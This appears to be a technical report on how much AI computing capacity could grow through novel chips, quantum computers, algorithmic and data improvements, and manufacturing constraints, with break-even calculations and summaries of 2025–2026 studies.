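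They support this by comparing a NOT gate with a simulation of it. The gate performs one operation per clock cycle, but simulating its voltages and currents can take a computer millions of operations. Far more therefore happens physically in the chip than its logic uses. They admit that this doesn't mean anyone can use the extra activity. A falling stone would also take many operations to simulate in detail, but nobody can use it to multiply matrices.

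One Ising machine solved problems with 1,440 magnets more than 1,000 times as fast as ordinary processors, and another used 10 to 100 times less energy than ordinary processors. But prototypes of this kind often lose their speed advantage on larger problems because loading and reading the data takes too long. Both results are also weak evidence of how the machines would compare with AI accelerators, which are far more efficient than ordinary processors at the arithmetic of neural networks.

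Katti and colleagues base part of their case on the claim that conventional silicon can't use less than about 100 femtojoules per operation. At 4 bits, Rubin already uses about 67, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the minimum is 0.2. Analogue designs therefore have to compete with conventional chips that are still becoming more efficient.

The roadmaps are more modest than the efficiency claims. Aifer and colleagues expect developers first to show an advantage on particular tasks, then to build larger chips, and finally to fit them into ordinary computer systems. Most published machines are still small. Katti and colleagues see the best early uses in sensors, drones and robots, where power is scarce and data arrives one piece at a time. Perkowitz warns that most of the new approaches "may never reach wide use", because the investment in silicon is so large, but he thinks hybrids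 could help sooner. In *A New Kind of Computer*, Lightmatter likewise presents its photonic processor as a glimpse of the future and says that today's problem is connecting millions of ordinary chips.

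## Quantum computers and AI workloads

Unlike the prototypes described so far, which aim to do arithmetic faster or with less energy, a quantum computer would do arithmetic far more slowly. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) estimates that a future machine with 10,000 error-corrected qubits could do about 10,500 16-bit multiplications per second. That is nearly 20 billion times slower than NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a workshop report, quantum operations are unlikely to become faster than ordinary ones, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer of them. Quantum computers might therefore raise effective compute for some tasks, but they would add almost nothing to capacity in FLOP/s.

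### Why a quantum computer doesn't try every answer

A qubit is a physical system with two states, 0 and 1, and a number called an amplitude for each. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each combination of 0s and 1s, and a single operation can change them all.

A quantum computer can compute a function for every input in one run, which is why many people believe it tries all answers at once. But a measurement then returns the result for just one input, chosen at random, so a laptop that picked an input at random would do as well. A quantum computer differs in that its amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative and cancel each other out. This is called interference, and a quantum algorithm is useful only if it makes the wrong answers cancel.

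Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm shows how this works. Suppose one of four items is the right one. The machine starts with an amplitude of ½ for each item, which gives each a probability of ¼. A checking step flips the sign of the right item's amplitude, so the average of the four amplitudes drops to ¼. The machine then reflects every amplitude about that average, replacing each amplitude a with 2 × ¼ − a. The wrong items' amplitudes become 0 and the right item's becomes 1, so a measurement is certain to find the right item after one check.

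Each round does less as the number of items grows. Finding one item among N takes about 0.79 × √N rounds, or 785 for a million items, while an ordinary computer needs 500,000 checks on average. This quadratic speed-up is the best possible. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that every quantum algorithm for unstructured search needs a number of checks that grows at least as fast as √N.

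Some problems have structure that allows much more cancellation. Peter Shor's algorithm factors a large number by finding how often a certain function repeats, and the amplitudes that don't fit the repetition cancel. Quantum computers also suit simulations of molecules and materials, because the state of a quantum system has exponentially many amplitudes, which qubits can represent directly. For both tasks, the speed-up over the best known classical methods is usually called exponential. Nobody has proved that there is no fast classical method for factoring, but *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) treats the long failure to find one as strong evidence that none exists.

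### When a quadratic speed-up pays off

Grover's algorithm matters most for AI because almost any task can be treated as a search. For example, a developer could use it to search for a good network design. Whether it would save time depends on how much slower each quantum operation is than a classical one.

Suppose each trial takes 10⁴ operations, an error-corrected quantum operation takes 10 microseconds, and a classical accelerator does 10¹⁵ operations per second. A trial then takes the quantum computer 0.1 seconds and the accelerator 10⁻¹¹ seconds. For a search that needs N classical trials or √N quantum ones, the two machines finish together when

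√N × 0.1 = N × 10⁻¹¹

This gives √N = 10¹⁰ and N = 10²⁰. A search of that size takes the quantum computer 10¹⁰ trials of 0.1 seconds each, or about 32 years. The quantum computer is slower than the accelerator on any smaller search.

These inputs are illustrative. In general, if a quantum trial takes t_Q, a classical one takes t_C, and M quantum trials replace Mᵈ classical ones, the break-even time is

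t_Q × (t_Q/t_C)^(1/(d − 1))

For a quadratic speed-up, d is 2 and the time is t_Q²/t_C. Making quantum operations ten times faster therefore shortens it 100-fold.

| Change to the example | Break-even time |
|---|---|
| None | 32 years |
| 100 operations per trial | 116 days |
| 200 million operations per trial | 630,000 years |
| 1 microsecond per quantum operation | 116 days |
| 170 microseconds per quantum operation | 9,200 years |
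| 1,000 accelerators against one quantum computer | 32,000 years |
| Cubic speed-up (d = 3) | 2.8 hours |
| Quartic speed-up (d = 4) | 3.6 minutes |

The third row is the work of processing one token in the 10,000 × 10,000 layer from the first section. Buying more quantum computers helps only if the number of accelerators stays fixed. With a thousand of each, every quantum computer would still take 32 years to break even, because each pair would repeat the original comparison.

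The 170 microseconds come from *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020), which estimates that a superconducting machine takes that long to run one error-corrected Toffoli gate, the reversible gate described earlier. If a trial takes only 100 Toffoli gates, the quantum computer breaks even with a single processor core after 2.4 hours. Breaking even takes 100 days against a classical system 1,000 times as fast as one core, and 280 years against one a million times as fast.

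Babbush and colleagues also calculated break-even times for simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random changes and keeps mostly the improvements. A quantum computer would take 320 days to break even against one core and 880 years against the 1,000-fold system. If Toffoli gates were 100 times faster, the 880 years would fall to 32 days. A quartic speed-up would break even in under five hours even against the million-fold system, but the researchers don't expect one for this task.

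Hoefler and colleagues calculate how much work each trial could contain if a quantum computer had 10⁶ seconds (about 12 days) to outperform a specialised classical chip with as many transistors as an A100. With a quadratic speed-up, a trial could contain only 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication, so no useful search would fit. A cubic speed-up would allow 45,800 multiplications per trial, and a quartic one 2.8 million.

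The two analyses agree that quadratic speed-ups aren't enough, although Babbush and colleagues assume slower quantum gates and Hoefler and colleagues assume a much stronger classical machine. Both leave out several quantum overheads. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), which addresses a finance problem, reaches a less pessimistic estimate by using better circuits but still finds an advantage only on very large problems. Quadratic speed-ups would become useful if error correction became about 1,000 times faster, or if the task couldn't be split among many classical processors.

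### Loading data and reading answers

In 2009, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm that solves a system of linear equations Ax = b with N unknowns in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of N. Many machine learning methods involve solving such equations, so researchers proposed quantum versions of these methods, which seemed to offer more than a quadratic speed-up.

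The computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out the catches in a 2015 commentary, *Read the fine print*. The speed-up holds only under four conditions:

- The machine can quickly load b into the amplitudes of its qubits.
- It can apply the matrix A efficiently, for instance because most entries are zero.
- A is well-conditioned, which means that small changes in b don't cause huge changes in x.
- The user needs only limited information about x, such as one average, because x exists only as amplitudes.

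Loading data into a quantum computer can take long enough to cancel out its speed advantage. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that the future quantum computer they consider could take in 1 gigabit per second, 10,000 times less than a classical chip. At that rate, loading the weights of a trillion-weight model at 4 bits each would take more than an hour, while two Rubin chips could read them in about 13 milliseconds. A quantum random-access memory could in theory supply data faster, but Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) note in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the classical processors needed to run such a memory could often solve the problem themselves.

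Reading out the answer is just as hard. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, enough in principle to represent a trillion weights, but each measurement gives only 40 bits. Extracting a trillion weights at four bits each would take at least 100 billion runs of the whole algorithm.

Some claimed speed-ups disappeared even when the loading problem was set aside. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. It assumed that a few underlying tastes explain most of a huge table of customers' product preferences, and that a data structure could quickly load any row of the table into amplitudes.

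Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate supervised by Aaronson, set out to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum one, but found one that could in 2018. The data structure used by the quantum algorithm also lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random with a probability proportional to their squares. A small sample of rows and columns picked this way is enough to approximate the whole table. Tang and others later found similar classical algorithms to match several other quantum learning algorithms that rely on a few underlying factors. Quantum computers can still have a smaller, polynomial advantage in these cases, and the results don't remove the speed-up for sparse equations that have no such simple pattern.

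### The best case for quantum learning

Zhao and colleagues, several of them at Google, have the strongest current reply to these objections. For each incoming data sample, their algorithm slightly rotates the quantum computer's amplitudes and then discards the sample, so it never stores the dataset. After enough samples, the rotations add up to nearly the same operation as a lookup in the complete dataset. An algorithm that needs Q such lookups needs a number of samples proportional to Q².

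A quantum computer can provably classify data with D features using a number of qubits that grows only with a power of log D, while a classical machine that sees the same samples needs memory almost proportional to D. The proof doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, and it covers reading out a compact classical model that can label new examples. In simulations on film reviews and gene-activity data, fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits matched classical methods that needed 10,000 to a million times as much memory.

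The advantage is in memory, though, and ordinary memory is cheap. Storing a million times 60, or 60 million, numbers at 32 bits each takes 240 megabytes. One Rubin chip has 1,200 times that much memory. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory may well be faster.

Memory becomes scarce only for much larger problems, and the quantum computer would take a long time to load those. A linear system with a trillion unknowns needs at least about a trillion samples. Loading them would take 116 days at one 10-microsecond operation per sample, while the unknowns would fit in the memory of 14 Rubin chips. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the machine could process many samples in parallel, but they have not yet worked out how much time this would save.

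The case for quantum computers is stronger when the data is already quantum, because no classical data has to be loaded. In *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (*Science*, 2022), Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues studied how many copies of an unknown quantum state a learner needs to predict its properties. A learner who measures each copy separately may need exponentially more copies as the system grows. For some of these tasks, a quantum computer that stores two copies and measures them together needs exponentially fewer. The team demonstrated a substantial advantage using up to 40 noisy qubits on a Google processor. This advantage applies to data from quantum sensors and physics experiments, not to text or images.

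The baseline matters when judging commercial claims of quantum speed-ups. IBM (2026) reports that the energy company E.ON achieved a 15-fold speed-up in quantum machine learning for power grids. The baseline was an older IBM quantum processor, so the result doesn't show that the new one is faster than a classical computer.

### Error-corrected machines in late 2026

Noise disturbs qubits so easily that long computations need error correction. Engineers encode one logical qubit in many physical qubits and repeatedly measure whether neighbouring qubits still match, which reveals errors without revealing the encoded information. Each added physical qubit can also fail, so this helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, about 1% for the widely used surface code. Below that threshold, the logical error rate falls exponentially as the code gets larger.

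The lowest error rate so far comes from Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine, which uses electrically charged atoms. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used 73 physical qubits (37 for data and 36 for checks) to store one logical qubit. They saw three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 correction rounds each, or about five errors per million rounds. Each step up in code size cut errors about 12-fold. The best comparable figure for Google's superconducting Willow chip is 772 errors per million rounds, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

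Storing a qubit is easier than computing with it. With a smaller code, an operation on two logical qubits failed about 70 times per million. The operations tested were also Clifford operations, which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. A useful quantum computer needs at least one other kind of operation, usually supplied by qubits specially prepared in "magic states". Lavasani and colleagues have yet to demonstrate magic states with their code.

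A more compact code on the same machine fits two logical qubits into 20 data qubits, and each logical qubit has 46 errors per million rounds. According to *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026), the first scientifically useful machines would need error rates between one per million operations and one per 100 million.

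Superconducting machines are faster but less accurate. Their qubits use the same Josephson junctions as superconducting digital logic, but the two technologies are different. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) demonstrates a full set of Clifford operations on a 107-qubit chip. In *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026), one such operation failed about 6% of the time, even after the team discarded runs with detected errors.

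In July 2026 IBM announced a computation on 70 logical qubits that it said classical computers couldn't practically reproduce. The method detects errors and discards the affected runs instead of correcting the errors. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a 64-qubit version that keeps only about one run in 2,600. Researchers later simulated an earlier version of the experiment in about 159 hours of H100 time, using a shortcut that the current design blocks. The task, producing random samples from a complicated distribution, has no known use in AI.

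The developers' plans go much further:

| Machine or target | Date | Logical qubits | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department target | Late 2028 | 100 | 100,000 "hard" operations |
| IBM Starling | 2029 | 200 | 100 million |
| IBM Blue Jay | 2033 or later | 2,000 | 1 billion |

The first row comes from The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026), which gives 438 hard operations as IBM's best so far. The other two rows combine IBM's June 2026 investment announcement with Tom's Hardware's *IBM is building a large-scale quantum computer* (2025). Quantinuum (2026) also plans a general-purpose error-corrected machine, Apollo, by 2029.

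Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with one error per trillion operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). Seven more increases in code size would be enough if each kept cutting errors 12-fold, but nobody has tested whether that holds for codes that large. A code of that size uses 331 data qubits and 330 check qubits per logical qubit, so the projection seems to count only the data qubits, and the real number could be about twice as high.

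Even these plans fall far short of what the search example needs to break even, which is 10¹⁴ quantum operations, a million times more than Starling is meant to run. Quantinuum also gives up speed for accuracy. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a Toffoli gate would take about 17 milliseconds on a machine that uses charged atoms. At that speed, the search example would take about 90 million years to break even.

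### Which AI work could gain

The most promising way for quantum computers to help AI is indirectly, by calculating the properties of molecules that classical methods handle badly. An ordinary AI model could then learn from the results. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the best applications of quantum computers because the problems offer exponential speed-ups and need little data. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical uses of this kind will take between a billion and a trillion operations, so Blue Jay would only reach the bottom of that range. AI models that interpret data from quantum sensors or experiments could benefit sooner. Classifying data streams too large to store is a more distant possibility.

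Training today's models has none of the features that make these tasks promising. It takes in trillions of words of ordinary data and produces up to trillions of weights, which must be read out. The computation is mainly matrix multiplication, which accelerators do very quickly and in parallel. Hoefler and colleagues list many current machine-learning training methods among the likely dead ends because their known quantum speed-ups are only quadratic. No theorem rules out a better algorithm, but until someone finds one, there is no basis for including a gain from quantum computers in a forecast of AI's computing capacity.

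## Measured gains from new model architectures and training methods

Better software has already produced gains as large as those most hardware prototypes promise. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about the same amount of computation, yet the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses these and other GPT models to calculate that the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year. At that rate, matching the newer model with 2020 methods would have taken between 32 and about 3,000 times as much computation.

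### How researchers measure a better algorithm

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the computation the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the computation the new one needs. If the old method takes 10²² FLOP and the new one 2 × 10²¹, the gain is 5. Developers rarely train a large model with outdated methods to make this comparison, so researchers usually have to infer the gain from models built in different years.

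In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to data on 230 models, relating computation and release date to how well a model predicts text. They found that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months and fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They also estimated that the computation used for training grew about 10-million-fold, so algorithms contributed less than hardware and spending.

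The method assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any one time. But the developers with the most computation often have the best methods too, so the formula can attribute the effect of one advantage to the other. Anson Ho, who led the study, accepts that correcting for this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

Another difficulty is that a benchmark often becomes too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. They assumed that

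score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to F, the computation used in training:

C = k ln F + b

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and k for how much additional computation helps. Estimates of k from Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from computation alone, a developer would have to multiply the computation, F, by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

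The estimate of k rests on three families of four models each, and because k is in the exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the result. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. The full range for the yearly gain runs from none to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues also assumed that the gain is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

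The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a higher estimate in December 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of 12 score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI tracked the least computation anyone had used to reach that level since 2023. That amount fell 16-fold per year at the median and 57-fold in a weighted average, but the yearly declines for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold.

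These figures measure how fast other developers catch up with a leading model. Those developers can train a smaller model on the leader's answers, which is called distillation, and the leader's training doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, first objected that the result depended on two inefficient models. When MIRI removed them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, but he agreed that threefold a year is too low for catching up.

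### Small steps or one large one

Where the gains came from affects how likely they are to continue. Genewein and colleagues attribute them largely to many incremental changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The 2024 study supports this view, estimating that the transformer produced about a sevenfold gain, only 20% of nine years' progress on a logarithmic scale.

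Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied the question experimentally and got a very different answer. They replaced a small transformer's modern features with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed.

| Modern feature | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the curve applied inside each layer) | 1.17-fold |
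| Newer way of encoding word order | 1.44-fold |
| Rescaling signals before each step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| Adam, a newer rule for adjusting weights | 1.67-fold |
| Newer schedule for the size of adjustments | Under 1.05-fold |

Even these small gains don't multiply when combined. Four changes that should together have reduced the compute needed 3.55-fold reduced it only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that a modern model's features depend on one another, so replacing one does more harm than lacking it did in an older design. Improvements of this size can't account for a 22,000-fold gain.

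They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and has to compress all the earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and can use any of them, through attention, when it processes a new one. During training it can also process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits GPUs.

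Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and measured the loss, or prediction error. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get below a certain loss, which they put at 1.9. The rest followed the formula

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is the computation used in training and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The measured advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. A transformer with older features had an exponent of 0.089, so the small steps barely changed how performance improves with scale.

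They found one other gain that grows with scale, which comes from better balancing model size against the amount of training text. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most additional computation to make models larger. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's rule wastes more computation as training runs get larger.

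Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Source of the gain | Gain by 2023 | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, changes the experiments didn't cover, or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference. The extrapolation is the weakest part of the work because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the trend by five orders of magnitude. Even with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range, changing the gap between their exponents by 25% could lower the total to 485-fold or raise it to about 36,000-fold. Kaplan's rule was wrong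 partly because his group had derived it from small models, and this extrapolation runs the same risk.

Still, the study suggests how a rare breakthrough could produce a steady trend. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, its invention in 2017 would have produced larger gains every year as developers bought more computation. In yearly data, these gains would look much like a stream of small improvements.

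Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, may be a second breakthrough. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the change in pace came several months before the first of these models, and the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

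### The contribution of data

Most of the studies above count better training data as algorithmic progress or leave it out. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of the gain. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark covers them. Part of the measured gain is therefore a change in what models are good at, though mostly one that users want.

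In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest design and data together reduced it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, compared with the 44-fold reduction from multiplying the two separate gains.

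Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model may learn more from a bigger, messier collection of text. They also think the main value of better designs was to make very large training runs possible by preventing failures that appear only at scale, a benefit that experiments with small models can't measure.

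### More weights without more computation

Mixture-of-experts models can grow in size without a proportional increase in computation per token. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, every token uses every weight, so a model with ten times as many weights needs about ten times as many operations per token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest block of weights in most layers with many smaller blocks, called experts. A small network, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

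DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. At two operations per weight, a token takes 74 billion FLOP, about 18 times fewer than the 1.34 trillion needed by a dense model of the same size, which would use every weight. The compute-equivalent gain is smaller because it compares models that perform equally well, and the dense model would probably perform better if trained on the same text.

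Researchers disagree about the result of that comparison. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed published tests and put the gain in training at no more than twofold. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Tillman cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. Both studies found that the gain grows with scale, so a single growth curve can't fit both figures.

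The mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic but not memory. All 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's weights have to be stored, which at 8 bits each takes the memory of three Rubin chips. The design also makes it harder to run a chip at full speed. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, plus one that every token uses, so each of the 256 handles one token in 32 on average. Rubin has to use each weight it reads on about 450 tokens to reach full speed, so it would need to process about 14,400 tokens together. Mixture-of-experts models therefore need less arithmetic, which chips have in abundance, but put more strain on memory, the part that Dettmers expects to stop progress.

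### Candidates to replace the transformer

Attention needs more computation and a larger key-value cache as texts get longer. Most proposed successors return to a fixed-size memory, as in the LSTM, but in a form that GPUs can train quickly. Mamba, published in 2023, is the best-known example.

In 2024 NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion weights on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models, which have a fixed-size memory that can't hold everything they read, matched the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying from a prompt or learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers did slightly better than the transformer.

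Larger hybrids have had mixed results. The Chinese company MiniMax released one with 456 billion weights in January 2025 but went back to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its engineers said hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests but were worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. That same month, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported that its hybrid Kimi Linear, with 48 billion weights, outperformed full attention. It generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context, but its training was only about 1.16 times as efficient. In these tests, hybrids mainly reduced the computation needed to process long texts. None of the three companies showed a training advantage that grows with scale the way the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did.

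Such an advantage would be hard to spot in a small test. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest past advances took large amounts of computation to develop and validate. A better design could therefore already exist and look unremarkable. Tillman adds that its advantage should become easier to notice as training runs grow. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM.

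### How much room is left

Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, twice as many as it allows for chip technology. It puts the computation a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime at 10²⁴ FLOP, and compares this with an assumed 10²⁹ FLOP to train GPT-6, then a future model. If the model's operations were as useful as the brain's, the model would be five orders of magnitude less efficient at learning. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders for software that improves on the brain, which gives a range of 9 to 15 with a midpoint of 12.

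The figure for the brain matches Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over about 30 years, and his plausible range extends two orders of magnitude in either direction. The figure for GPT-6 is a bigger problem, because Forethought assumed that its training compute would exceed GPT-4's by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Tillman puts the largest training runs in 2026 at about 10²⁶ FLOP. If a model trained with that much compute matched a person, the gap would be two orders of magnitude rather than five.

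Improvements on the brain account for seven of the 12 orders of magnitude at the midpoint, and they are the least certain step. Forethought argues that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that they could learn from better material, and that evolution searches blindly and has to satisfy biological constraints. These are good reasons to doubt that the brain is the best possible learner, but they don't establish how much better a learner could be, and the range of 4 to 10 orders spans a factor of a million.

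It is also unclear whether developers are getting closer to the brain's way of learning, which needs far fewer examples. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and thinks developers have mainly widened and improved the data. The brain is good evidence that a more efficient learner is possible, but past gains may have come from better data instead, so they are a poor guide to how soon anyone will build one.

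### Why the pace is so hard to project

The published rates differ enormously once they compound:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 41-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 180-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 7,800-fold |
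| Anson Ho's best guess, all training included | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |
| MIRI's median, catching up | 16-fold | 1 million-fold |

The rates partly measure different things, because only some include distillation or the later stages of training. Anson Ho's own guess has an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold, and he says it might change from day to day.

New architectures and training methods have a better record than any other route to a large gain in effective compute. Even the lowest rate in the table slightly exceeds the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in computation per dollar. The evidence comes from complete, working models, many of them widely used, whereas the largest claims for analogue and superconducting chips come from projections.

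The record is a poor basis for a forecast, though, because the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more computation each year. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to that of LSTMs, but stays at twice that of dense transformers. Anyone using the LSTM baseline would therefore keep measuring rapid progress even if nobody invented anything new.

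Past gains may also have depended on growth in training computation. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Tillman reports a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in computation, but only a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly all of it from the transformer. Future gains could still exceed past ones, because bigger training runs may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile. Anson Ho also points out that models improved over the year before he wrote, although training computation grew little, and he thinks better data is the most likely reason.

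If most large gains need growing computation, a limit on hardware would slow algorithmic progress too. A forecaster who expects chips and budgets to stall can't assume that algorithms will keep improving at their past rate and make up the difference.

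## Forecasts of how soon a new technology could add capacity

A new kind of chip adds no capacity until factories can make it in volume and data-centre owners have installed it. On current lead times, a chip that existing factories can make might take four to six years to go from a working prototype to large numbers in data centres. One that needs its own factory would probably take closer to ten years.

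### From a working device to a data centre

Designers first need software that can lay out a chip's billions of components and check them before anyone makes the chip. This software relies on a factory's measurements of how its transistors and wires behave. Superconducting circuits still lack mature software of this kind. Even with good software, a new chip takes two to three years to design, according to Hooker.

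The next problem is yield, the share of finished chips that work. If defects fall at random with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A without a defect is

yield = e^(−A × D)

An H100 chip covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of such chips would have no defects. With one defect per square centimetre, which would be a good result for a young technology, only one in 3,000 would have none, though spare circuits can make many faulty chips usable. At that same density, 61% of chips measuring half a square centimetre would have no defects, so new processes tend to start with small chips.

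A design in ordinary silicon, such as Vaire's reversible chip, can be made in an existing factory if it has spare capacity. Spare capacity was scarce in the third quarter of 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, was short of capacity for its two most advanced processes, and that Nvidia and Apple held most of what it had. A new material or device needs its own production line. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, estimates that a major factory upgrade takes about two years and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five.

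The finished chip then needs packaging, which joins it to its memory, and software that lets customers run their models on it. Buyers will want to test a small system before they order thousands. Epoch AI argues that AI investors generally also proceed in stages, expanding tenfold and checking the returns before deciding whether to expand again, rather than paying for a thousandfold expansion at once. A challenger going from 10,000 chips to 10 million would need three such steps.

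The estimates at the start of this section assume that design takes two to three years and the expansion takes about as long. They add four to five years if the technology needs a new factory and investors wait for a finished design before building it. Companies can shorten the total by overlapping some of this work, but a failed test or a second version of the chip would lengthen it.

### Shortages in late 2026

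Memory may be the hardest part to buy. SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, warns that the shortage could last through 2030, and it has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron has already sold most of its 2027 output, and its new factories, due in 2028, won't ease the shortage immediately (VGC, *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027*). Higher spending increases supply only slowly because memory has become so complicated to make (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

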